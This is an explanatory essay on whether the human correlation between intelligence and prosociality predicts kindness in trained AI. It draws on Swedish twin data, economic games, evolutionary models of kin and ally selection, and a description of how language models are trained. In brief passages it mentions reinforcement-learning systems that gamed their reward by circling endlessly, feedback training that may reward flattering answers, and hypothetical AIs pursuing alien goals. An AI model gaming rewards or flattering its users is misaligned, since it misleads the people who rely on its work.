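# Why the human link between intelligence and prosociality may not carry over to trained AI

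## What is the argument about intelligence and kindness in AI?

Whether more intelligent AI will also be kinder is disputed in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. On several measures, more intelligent people are somewhat more willing to help and cooperate with others, and some writers infer that the same will be true of AI. Critics reply that human ancestors depended on the relatives and allies they lived among, which may have shaped both their intelligence and their kindness. They argue that a mind with a different history need not have both.

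### Sumner's claim and the answer to it

The economist Scott Sumner sees agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent, and is cautiously optimistic that the trend will continue once AI surpasses humans, according to *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025) by Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor. Sumner argued for this view at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers, in 2025, both in a conversation with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and in a debate that the podcast Doom Debates released as *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). McCluskey guesses that Sumner is extrapolating mainly from human trends, and thinks the animal kingdom would yield something similar, such as the cooperation among single cells that produced multicellular organisms. However, he doubts that humans would be among those such AIs cooperate with.

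Sumner's position, as McCluskey reports it in *further thoughts on ai ethics* (2025), owes more to the philosopher Richard Rorty than to standard moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. McCluskey takes it to mean that moral claims can be true only in a weak sense, relative to a society and its history. Sumner still expects wiser agents to correct moral mistakes. He thinks an AI that departed from its makers' values would probably have better ethics than one that shared them. For example, he thinks that if Nazis built an AI and failed to give it Nazi values, it would empathise more with Jews than the AI they had intended would. He mainly disputes highly confident predictions that AI will destroy humanity, and even an unreliable moral trend is some evidence against them. McCluskey partly agrees. He thinks uncertainty about moral trends should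 keep a sensible estimate of the probability of doom below 90 per cent, but that getting it down to 50 per cent takes an analysis of the goals that training is likely to give an AI.

Many people reason in a similar way to Sumner. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants in all. In one, 362 people in Britain read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI that suddenly became far more intelligent. The instructions defined intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, but participants still rated the improved agent as more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair. The shift was about twice as large for the AI (effect size 1.07) as for the man (0.56). These findings show what people expect of AI and are not evidence about AI itself.

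Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky reject this expectation. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the page *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* accepts that at least some people grow kinder as they learn more and reflect on themselves. But it treats this as "a contingent fact about us" rather than a law about minds in general. Soares and Yudkowsky distinguish first-order preferences, which are what an agent wants, from second-order preferences, which are what it wants to want. A short-tempered man who wishes he were patient may, with enough insight, become patient. Wisdom makes him kinder because he already wanted to be that way. Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI's preferences of both orders to be odd, so that reflection would move it from one odd aim to another.

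Their simplest case is an AI whose only goal is to build tiny titanium cubes. As it became smarter, it would get better at building cubes, but it would not exchange that goal for friendship or justice, because the exchange would produce fewer cubes. The example shows that an intelligent AI could have such a goal. It doesn't show how often training would lead to one, and they expect a mixture of competing drives.

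In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yet in people the two do seem to be connected. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a 2024 paper by Dung, suggests that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans. Anyone defending that suggestion needs to explain the difference, and one way is to argue that the two have a common cause in humans that is missing in AI.

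### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of circumstances. A traveller who quickly finds another way home when their train breaks down shows it, and so does a burglar who works out when a family is on holiday. Psychologists usually measure people's performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge, which is narrower, so "more intelligent" means something slightly different in the human studies than in arguments about AI.

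Prosocial behaviour, such as giving up a seat on a crowded bus, benefits others but requires some sacrifice from the agent. A single act reveals little about why the agent did it. A cooperative disposition is a lasting tendency to benefit others even when doing so does not benefit the agent. For example, a woman with this disposition might find a wallet in a city she will never visit again and post it back to its owner. Strategic cooperation lasts only while it benefits the agent. For example, a shopkeeper might give correct change to his regular customers but cheat tourists, and his regulars may think he is honest for years. In ordinary talk, "kindness" suggests the disposition. The disposition is also what matters most in a very powerful AI, which might no longer benefit from cooperating with people.

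Two traits can go together because one causes the other or because a third factor causes both. In the first case, a direct effect, intelligence itself makes an agent more prosocial. For example, a student stops drumming when she works out that the sound carries through the wall, though this changes her behaviour only because she already minded disturbing people. In the second case, a common cause, neither trait produces the other, so changing one does not change the other. Umbrellas and wet shoes appear on the same days because rain brings both, but handing out umbrellas on a dry day will not make anyone's shoes wet.

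### The common-cause reply

The cause in question is natural selection, the process by which heritable traits become more or less common according to how they affect reproduction. It requires that individuals differ, that offspring tend to inherit the differences, and that some differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose that some hares in a snowy region have paler coats than others and that foxes catch the pale ones less often. Pale hares then leave more young, the young inherit pale coats, and after many generations most hares in the region are pale, though no hare aimed at this result. Natural selection can also shape brains, and so behaviour and feeling, and one set of living conditions can favour several traits at once. Snow, for example, may favour broad feet as well as pale coats. Someone who bred hares in a laboratory for broad feet alone would have no particular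 reason to expect pale coats.

Applied to AI, the reply runs as follows.

1. Among humans, intelligence and prosocial behaviour tend to go together.
2. They do so largely because of a common cause: natural selection among kin and allies who depended on one another favoured both. A direct effect of intelligence explains little of the link.
3. Where a common cause joins two traits, finding one of them in a new kind of agent is a reason to expect the other only if the same cause, or a substitute for it, has operated there too.
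4. The process that produces AI supplies neither that cause nor a substitute.

Conclusion: the human pattern gives little support to the expectation that more intelligent AI will be kinder.

Yudkowsky and Soares sketch a history that would support premise 2 in *Human Values Are Contingent*. Human ancestors had to guess who was a friend and who was about to betray them, and each could use its own brain as a template for the brains of others. Imitating other minds in this way led people to share their feelings, so that they wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. On this account, friendship derives distantly from the need for allies. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as a guess and admit that it is oversimplified. It also only partly fits the common-cause pattern, because a form of social intelligence does lead to empathy in the story, though only in a creature whose brain resembles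 the brains it is trying to predict, and an AI does not start training with such a brain.

People who believe in a direct effect deny premise 2. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as a sign that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. In a short online summary of his paper, Dung also repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists became supporters of Nazi Germany. This is suggestive, but a common cause would explain it equally well, since the scientists were all human.

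Dung answers that moral understanding does not bring moral motivation. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human intellect, might write excellent ethics papers yet care only about making paperclips. Some philosophers, called moral internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Dung replies that this is a condition on what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine that called killing wrong and then killed would fail the condition, but it would still be dangerous.

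The argument removes one reason to expect AI to be kind without giving any reason to expect it to be hostile. More intelligent systems might still turn out kinder, particularly because developers work to make them so. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that, among current systems, the more capable ones tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training and add that capable models without such training do not show the same agreement. If they are right, intelligence and kindness are correlated in today's AI because of developers' efforts, and the correlation will last only while those efforts continue.

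### How developers train a language model

Premise 4 depends on what training does. At the core of a current AI assistant is a large language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its output depends on a very large number of adjustable values, the parameters, and developers adjust them by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how bad an output was. For each parameter the training program calculates how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples. In symbols,

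θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the step.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so it is about 4.6 if that probability was 1 per cent and about 0.7 if it was 50 per cent. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction, but predicting human writing accurately takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story that a pretrained model from the AI company Anthropic helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue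 such a story well, a model has to represent what both characters believe and want. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters a model learns to simulate. Predicting that David would be generous would have lowered the loss just as well if he had been generous in the text.

Feedback training turns this predictor into a usable assistant. The model answers requests, people or models standing in for them judge the answers, and developers adjust the model's parameters to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Marks and colleagues explain that Anthropic reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and discourages inaccurate or harmful ones. They think that training after pretraining mainly refines the Assistant, one of many personas the model learned in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Developers can also use such training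 to shape a model's values and manner, a practice that RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Feedback training rewards answers the judges approve of, which often include kind answers and may include flattering ones.

Task training is reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on problems whose results a program can check, such as maths problems and coding tasks with tests. The system is rewarded for the result, so consideration for others counts only if the check includes it. Dung argues that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at maximising more or less any reward, and he mentions video-game systems that collected points by moving endlessly in circles. He leaves open whether the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks could also come from training on any reward.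 If it could not, a system's ability would place some limit on its goals. Improvements in ability increasingly come from work done after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

### Recreate, imitate or break

Training could affect the link between intelligence and prosociality in three ways. It might recreate the cause of the link by putting models under a pressure like the one that joined the two traits in humans. Feedback training is the obvious place to look for such a pressure, because people's responses to a model shape how it changes. Training might instead imitate the results. Clever and kind people have written a great deal, and a model that learns to predict their writing may show both traits together without having been under that pressure. Or training might break the link, if task training raises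 ability without raising prosociality.

More than one of these could be true of the same model, since it goes through every stage of training. If training recreates the cause, premise 4 is false and the human pattern becomes relevant evidence about AI, but if training breaks the link, the premise stands. Imitation is harder to judge. A copy of the human pattern might serve as the substitute that premise 3 allows for, but only if it holds up in situations no human author described and in models more capable than the people they learned from.

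## Are more intelligent people more cooperative?

Premise 1 of the argument holds that, among humans, more intelligent individuals tend to be more prosocial than less intelligent ones. Records of everyday behaviour support this, but laboratory experiments are less consistent. There, more intelligent people cooperate more when cooperating benefits them in the long run, but often do not when they gain nothing from it.

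### The Swedish register study

Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, matched the intelligence scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men, to official records of what they did years later. The scores come from military enlistment tests taken between 1969 and 1997, when Sweden required men to enlist at 18 or 19. More than 90 per cent of each year's men took the tests, which covered logic, verbal ability, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Conscripts had a reason to try hard, since higher scores led to more attractive positions.

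A man counted as a giver if he made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) or more to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015. He counted as a voter if he voted in the 2009 election to the European Parliament, when turnout was only 45.5 per cent. The third outcome was whether anyone in his household had owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity. Such cars typically cost more than similar conventional ones but pollute less. The data came from tax, election and vehicle records, so the men could not exaggerate their good deeds as people sometimes do in surveys.

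All three behaviours were more common at each higher level of ability. The table shows how much more likely each one was with each additional standard deviation of ability (about 15 IQ points). The figures for the published version come from Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*, and the others from Elinder and Erixson's 2023 working paper.

| Behaviour | All men, working paper | All men, published version | Within twin pairs, working paper |
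|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 40% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 31% | 11% |
| Eco-friendly car | 14% | 14% | 13% |

These are relative increases, and the absolute differences are smaller. About 17 in 100 men gave to charity, and one more standard deviation of ability added about 7. The working paper's figures imply correlations of roughly 0.19 with giving, 0.26 with voting and 0.05 with owning an eco-friendly car, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ability is a poor guide to whether a particular man gave, even though men with the highest score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest.

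About 3,000 women had also enlisted, all as volunteers. Among them, each additional standard deviation of ability was associated with a 22 per cent higher likelihood of giving and a 16 per cent higher likelihood of voting. The estimate for cars was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Comparing twins

A man might score well and give to charity because he grew up in a family that encouraged both. Elinder and Erixson therefore compared twin brothers, who usually have the same parents, home and school. Their model was

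y_ij = α + βC_ij + γP_ij + δ_j + ε_ij,

where y_ij records whether twin i in pair j gave, voted or had an eco-friendly car. C is his ability score and P is his score on a psychological assessment of traits such as emotional stability and persistence. The term δ_j stands for everything that the two brothers have in common, α is a constant and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. Because δ_j absorbs the family background, β shows whether the brother with the higher score also behaved more prosocially than his twin.

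The working paper has 5,890 pairs, and in 70 per cent of them the brothers' scores differed by at least one point on the army's nine-point scale. Within pairs, the effect of a one-standard-deviation higher score on giving fell from 7.6 to 4.7 percentage points, and the effect on voting fell from 12.9 to 4.8. Elinder and Erixson conclude that background factors explain almost half of the original relationship. The result for cars was barely statistically significant in the working paper, and *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* (Petrova, 2026) reports that it was not significant in the published version, which has 5,786 pairs.

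The comparison controls for upbringing better than it controls for genes. Elinder and Erixson identified twins by looking for people with the same biological parents who were born in the same quarter of the same year, and their main estimates pool identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, but fraternal twins share on average only about half of the genetic variants on which people differ. One fraternal twin might therefore score higher and give more because he inherited variants that affect both traits, and the pooled estimate would include that difference. A link of the same size among identical twins alone would rule this explanation out.

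In his final report to the study's funder, *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, Elinder (2019) says the associations are likely to be causal because they hold between twin brothers. The pooled estimate cannot establish this, because it is consistent with both a direct effect of intelligence and a common genetic cause. The working paper states more cautiously that twin comparisons only partly account for genetic differences.

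Intelligent people also tend to have more education and higher incomes, either of which might make them more generous. In the working paper, adjusting for education, income, marriage and parenthood barely changed the twin estimates. Petrova reports that, in the published version, education explains part of the relationship but income does not.

Another possibility is that more intelligent people are better at getting things done. Elinder's report describes a related study of vaccination against Covid-19, which protects other people as well as the person vaccinated. Swedes with higher ability were vaccinated sooner and in greater numbers, but the gap almost disappeared when people received pre-booked appointments instead of having to book their own. The trouble of booking seems to have caused most of the gap, and it may be similar for some of the gap in giving and voting, which also take some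 organisation. Elinder and Erixson add that less intelligent people may be just as prosocial in ways they did not measure, such as volunteering.

There is some evidence about motives too. In Elinder and Erixson's data, 581 of the men had rated their own altruism from 0 to 10, and each additional standard deviation of ability was associated with 0.15 of a standard deviation more altruism. Tyshko (2020), in *smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life study finds*, describes a study of 518 Chinese undergraduates in which the more intelligent students behaved more prosocially. The psychologists who ran the study attributed this to greater empathy and a stronger moral identity, which is roughly how much being moral matters to a person's sense of self. These results suggest that more intelligent people have a more cooperative disposition, though people do not always judge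 their own kindness accurately.

### The rules of the games

In economic games, researchers pay people according to the choices they and others make, and can control whether players will benefit later from cooperating. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one player's earnings in a version from *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026).

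| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 40 | 12 |
| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

Defecting earns a player 50 instead of 40 if the partner cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the partner defects. A player who cares only about their own earnings will therefore defect in a game played once, whatever they expect the partner to do. But if both players defect, they get 25 each, when they could have had 40 each by cooperating.

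Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose that after every round there is a 75 per cent chance of another, so that a game lasts four rounds on average, and that the partner plays a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect 4 × 40 = 160. A player who always defects gets 50 in the first round and 25 in each of the other three, or 125. Cooperating now pays even for someone with no concern for the partner. More generally, let R be the payoff when both cooperate and δ the chance of another round. Against a Grim partner, cooperating is at least as profitable as defecting when

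R/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (50 − R)/25.

When the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is 40, self-interested players can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 40 per cent. Steady cooperation under these conditions may be purely strategic.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member decides how much of their money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, including any who put in nothing. Suppose four people have $20 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $40. But someone who keeps their $20 while the other three contribute theirs ends up with $50, because they also receive a $30 share of the doubled pot.

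Contributing nothing always earns an individual the most, but *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reports that people typically contribute around half of their money when they play once. In repeated play, contributions usually decline. Many people will contribute only if others do, and they stop when they see others holding back.

How much people cooperate in such games is partly a stable trait. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) cites research in which a person's behaviour in the same game on two occasions correlated at around 0.7 to 0.8, and behaviour in different games at around 0.4. Some people therefore seem more disposed to cooperate than others, but these correlations don't show whether they also tend to be more intelligent.

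### Repeated games

The clearest laboratory evidence that intelligence helps people cooperate comes from repeated games. *How clever people help societies work together better* (Sofianos, Rustichini and Proto) describes experiments with 792 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers tested participants' intelligence two days beforehand and grouped them so that in some sessions people played only with others of similar intelligence. Each person played the prisoner's dilemma for money with an anonymous partner for an indefinite number of rounds, then started again with a new partner, for 45 minutes in total.

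The more and less intelligent groups cooperated about equally at first, according to the summary of this research in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*. VoxEU's *Why societies cooperate* reports that the more intelligent group then approached full cooperation, while cooperation in the less intelligent group declined. Sofianos and colleagues found much smaller differences when they grouped people by agreeableness, a personality trait they used as a measure of prosocial attitudes, instead of intelligence.

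The players' strategies help explain the gap. The blog post *cooperative smarts* (2015) quotes the researchers' estimates. Less intelligent participants used the "always defect" strategy more than half the time, while more intelligent participants hardly ever used it. The more intelligent participants used Grim or tit for tat, which copies the partner's previous move, about 67 per cent of the time, compared with around 45 per cent for the others. Both strategies cooperate with a cooperative partner and punish one who defects.

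When the researchers made cooperation less profitable in the long run, the difference disappeared, and the less intelligent participants were if anything slightly more cooperative. If the more intelligent participants had been cooperative by disposition, some of the difference should have remained. Sofianos and colleagues write that intelligent people are "not inherently more cooperative" but are quicker to learn from what happens. Other people can still benefit from this, since in groups of mixed ability the less intelligent participants gradually cooperated more and average earnings rose.

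Intelligent people may cooperate more partly because they make fewer mistakes. Gill and Rosokha asked 394 students to choose a complete strategy before each repeated game, which a computer then carried out. This meant that nobody could lose track of a plan or break off cooperation by accident, and the students' cognitive ability did not predict how much they cooperated. However, more able students were more likely to assume that others had worked out a good strategy, while less able students were more likely to treat others' choices as random.

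Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, found a similar pattern across repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. Jones compared universities rather than individuals, so other differences between their students could contribute. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* summarises another experiment, a ten-round game in which people's own ability did not predict whether they cooperated. Pairs with higher average ability did cooperate more, perhaps because more able players more often returned a partner's cooperation in the second round.

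### Games played once

Anonymous games played only once are a better measure of people's disposition to cooperate, because cooperating cannot earn them a reward later. Results from these games are mixed. Elinder and Erixson's review of laboratory experiments lists four studies that found a negative association between intelligence and generosity, two that found none, and three that found a positive one.

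Kanazawa and Fontaine report one of the negative results in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2013). They note that about half of players cooperate in such games, although defecting always earns more. They argue that human ancestors rarely dealt with anonymous partners they would never meet again, so people tend to act as though their reputation were at stake. They think more intelligent people understand more readily that it is not. The evolutionary part of this explanation is speculative. But if intelligent players defect because they understand the rules better, some of the cooperation by less intelligent players may come from misunderstanding rather than kindness.

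By contrast, a study by Millet and Dewitte, which Kanazawa and Fontaine discuss, found that people who contributed more than their share in a public goods game were more intelligent on average than people who contributed exactly their share or less. But those who contributed exactly their share were no more intelligent than those who contributed less. The participants had just watched the group narrowly miss its target twice, so a large contribution may have seemed particularly useful to them.

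In a 2014 study summarised in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who consistently maximised their own earnings had higher IQs. Psychological assessments suggested that these people behaved selfishly only when they expected no future consequences, and that they were good at long-term planning. Their cooperation was strategic, but a researcher who saw them only in repeated games might have mistaken it for kindness.

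Related experiments change how people think during a game instead of comparing people of different ability. The psychologist David Rand, in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), combined 67 such studies, with 17,647 participants. Some conditions encouraged intuition, for example by making people decide quickly, and others encouraged deliberation. Rand separated strategic cooperation from pure cooperation, which does not benefit the person who cooperates. Promoting intuition over deliberation increased pure cooperation by 17.3 per cent but made no significant difference to strategic cooperation.

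Rand's explanation is that intuition favours whatever usually benefits people in daily life, where they often meet again, while deliberation adjusts behaviour to the specific situation. Someone who stops to think in an anonymous game may realise that cooperation will not earn them anything. This suggests that reasoning alone does not usually lead people to sacrifice their own interests. It does not show that intelligent people are less kind, since people of any intelligence can act on intuition or deliberate.

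*Rethinking spontaneous giving* challenges this finding, reporting that extreme time pressure and mental fatigue push people towards selfish choices. It argues that people need at least a little effort to recognise that an unfamiliar game resembles everyday cooperation, and that some people cooperate because they apply a principle such as the Golden Rule. If so, how deliberation affects people may depend on the values they already hold.

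### How much of the link is disposition?

If intelligence reliably brought concern for others, psychopathy should be much less common among intelligent people. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, manipulation and often impulsive behaviour. People with more psychopathic traits tend to cooperate less in prisoner's dilemma games, according to research reviewed in *Take the Money and Run*. Later research has not supported the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who developed the first formal criteria for psychopathy and thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes the association between intelligence and scores on the standard psychopathy checklist as generally weak.

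Intelligence could have opposite associations with different psychopathic traits, which total scores would not show. A weak overall association is also compatible with the narrower cognitive deficits that Railton sees in psychopaths. But it is evidence against the idea that general intelligence does much to prevent callousness, and equally against the popular image of the psychopath as a mastermind.

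In repeated games, more intelligent people seem to cooperate more almost entirely for strategic reasons. The difference develops as they learn how their partners respond, and it disappears when the long-run reward for cooperating shrinks. Games played only once would reveal a strong link between intelligence and a cooperative disposition if there were one, but they show no consistent link. However, no study has measured how much of the overall human link comes from disposition and how much from strategy.

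The best evidence that intelligence is linked to a prosocial disposition comes from Sweden. More intelligent men there were more likely to make small donations to charity and to vote in European elections, which bring the person little in return, and they described themselves as more altruistic. However, the link is modest, comparing twins removes almost half of it, and some of the rest may reflect genes or better organisation. These outcomes also don't show how far people's concern extends, for instance to animals.

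The human evidence therefore supports premise 1 as a claim about prosocial behaviour. It gives much weaker support to the claim that intelligent people have more cooperative dispositions, which Sumner's optimism about AI depends on.

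## How could selection among kin and allies have produced both traits?

According to Premise 2, the human link arose mainly through natural selection among kin and allies who depended on one another. If so, the same way of life must have rewarded both helping others and being intelligent. Biologists have plausible explanations of how this could have happened. In their models, however, intelligence can also spread because it helps individuals exploit each other.

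### Helping relatives

Helping is costly, so it is not obvious why selection would ever favour it. The biologist William Hamilton solved part of the puzzle in 1964. Relatives often carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that inclines its carriers to help relatives can spread even if the helpers themselves leave fewer offspring. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

R × B > C,

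where C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. R is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited a particular gene of the helper's from the same recent ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

Suppose that sharing food in a famine leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. If the recipient is a full sister, R × B is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one offspring the helper loses, so selection favours sharing. For a first cousin, R × B is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, and selection would favour sharing only if it gave her more than eight extra offspring.

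Kinship alone can produce a great deal of cooperation without much intelligence. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012) mentions microbes and social insects such as ants as examples. The paper suggests that high relatedness may hold intelligence back, because animals that help everyone around them unconditionally don't need to work out whom to help. Kinship is therefore probably not enough to explain why kindness and intelligence go together.

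### The stake in an ally

People also help allies who are not related to them. In 2005 the biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed a rule for such cases that has the same form as Hamilton's. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, write it as

s × B > C,

where s is the stake, the degree to which the helper's own success depends on the recipient's. The table applies both rules to the famine example. The stakes in it are invented for illustration.

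| Recipient | R or s | R or s × 3 | Does selection favour helping at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sister | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| First cousin | 0.125 | 0.375 | No |
| Only available hunting partner | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Partner with one possible replacement | 0.35 | 1.05 | Just |
| Partner with many possible replacements | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | No |

Helping no longer brings the helper a net benefit when its stake in the recipient falls below one third. The stake falls because the helper has found other partners or learned to hunt alone. The recipient still needs help as much as before, and giving it requires no greater sacrifice.

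The recipient does not have to repay the favour. If a woman nurses her hunting partner through an illness, she benefits when he hunts with her again, which he will do anyway because it benefits him too. She would still prefer somebody else to nurse him. Tomasello and colleagues accept that the rule does not remove this temptation to leave the helping to others, and point out that the same is true of helping a brother.

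*Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) treats relatedness as one of several sources of interdependence. Parents depend on each other to raise their children, and soldiers in a unit depend on each other to survive. Maasai herders in East Africa create interdependence deliberately through partnerships called osotua, or "umbilical cord". Osotua partners must give each other livestock in times of need and expect no repayment. Interdependence can also be negative, as between rivals who can gain only at each other's expense.

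Returning favours can itself give people a stake in each other's welfare. If a reliable friend dies, a person loses a source of future favours. Barclay (2020), in *Reciprocity creates a stake in one's partner*, uses two mathematical models to show that selection can then favour helping the friend more than the exchange requires, even when the help is anonymous. Strategic cooperation could therefore produce something closer to a cooperative disposition, though only towards that partner.

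### Competing to be chosen

Where people can choose their partners, they have to compete to be chosen. Suppose two hunters catch 12 kilograms of meat a day together but only 3 each alone. A greedy hunter who keeps 9 kilograms does well until his partner finds someone who shares equally. The greedy hunter then has to hunt alone and gets 3 kilograms a day, when he could have had 6 by sharing. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that the human sense of fairness evolved through this kind of partner choice.

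Biologists call the wider process social selection, a concept Mary Jane West-Eberhard developed around 1980. In *Runaway social selection for displays of partner value and altruism* (2007), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse suggests that this process could have become self-reinforcing. In his account, people prefer partners who have a lot to offer and who offer it mainly to their close partners. Choosy people and generous people therefore tend to end up together, and both do well. Their descendants inherit both the preference and the generosity, so the standard for being chosen keeps rising. In *Social selection is a powerful explanation for prosociality* (2016), he compares this with sexual selection, which can produce extreme traits because they attract mates.

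Nesse thinks runaway selection might have shaped traits including altruism, empathy and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want). If he is right, partner choice favoured both kindness and one form of intelligence, so it could be a common cause of both.

Generosity may also advertise other qualities. In *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) propose that cooperation evolved as an honest signal of a person's quality as a mate, ally or competitor. For example, a hunter who regularly feeds the whole camp shows that he is skilled, because an unskilled hunter could not catch enough. But someone who is generous only to impress others has no reason to be generous in secret. Competition to be chosen can favour kindness or merely a display of it, depending on how well the choosers can tell the difference.

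### Finding food and raising children together

Tomasello and colleagues combine the stake and partner choice in their interdependence hypothesis, which holds that human cooperation began when people could no longer feed themselves alone. They think this may have started about two million years ago, when the climate became cooler and drier and early humans faced more competition for plant foods. Scavenging from large carcasses was one alternative, but it took several individuals to keep other carnivores away. The others could drive off anyone who tried to take all the meat, or avoid them next time. Perhaps around 800,000 years ago, active hunting and gathering in small parties replaced scavenging.

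Their model of this life is a game called the stag hunt. Each of two hunters can catch a hare alone or give up the hare to go after a stag, which is worth far more but takes both hunters to catch. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects the partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too. The risk is that one hunter gives up his hare and the other does not come. To avoid this, the hunters need to communicate and understand each other's intentions.

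A good partner in such a hunt has to be both willing to share and competent. Tomasello and colleagues argue that people chose partners for both qualities, avoiding those who hogged food or shirked and preferring those who coordinated and communicated well. This kind of partner choice is the most direct way one cause could have produced both traits, since a hunter who lacked either quality would often have been left behind.

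In the second step of the hypothesis, groups grew larger and competed with one another. People now had to cooperate with group members they barely knew, and they developed shared customs, social norms and a bias towards their own group. The kindness this step would favour is therefore partly kindness to insiders.

Much of the evidence comes from comparing children with chimpanzees. In one experiment, pairs of chimpanzees could reach food on a platform only if both pulled a rope. They often succeeded when the food was in two piles, but when it was in a single pile, the dominant animal often took everything and the other lost interest in helping. Three-year-old children worked together in both conditions. The comparison shows that humans are better suited to sharing what they gain together, but not which ancient conditions made them so.

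Shared child care may also have started the process. The anthropologists Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes argue that human infants depended on care from adults other than their mothers, so infants who were better at attracting attention and care were more likely to survive. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) try to reconcile this argument with the interdependence hypothesis. They accept that shared care probably played an important role, since infants show cooperative skills long before they could join a hunt. Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik similarly propose that shared care made human ancestors more prosocial, which then helped their ape-like intelligence develop further. Tomasello and colleagues had earlier objected that shared care explains the motivation to cooperate better than it explains the thinking needed to plan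 together.

### Why the same life rewards intelligence

Intelligence needs a substantial benefit to evolve because brains use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's oxygen, according to McNally and colleagues. The social intelligence hypothesis holds that the benefit came mainly from dealing with other members of the species. In *Social intelligence, human intelligence and niche construction*, Sterelny (2007) favours a social explanation partly because changes in climate affect many species at once, so they do not explain why intelligence and cooperation increased so much in the human lineage.

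Living among allies requires several mental skills, including keeping track of relationships. Monkeys do this to some extent. *In the Light of Evolution* (2011) describes experiments in which wild baboons reacted more strongly to recorded calls when a low-ranking animal seemed to be threatening a higher-ranking one. Anyone who relies on favours also has to remember who returned them and who made excuses.

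Detecting cheats is harder. *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) argues that reciprocity between unrelated individuals would be roughly as stable as helping between kin if cooperators could reliably find one another. They often can't, because judging intentions takes skill and cheats benefit from hiding theirs. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an artificial agent with some of this skill. It infers from other agents' behaviour whether they are like itself and cooperates if they are. When the researchers added it to evolutionary simulations, cooperation emerged.

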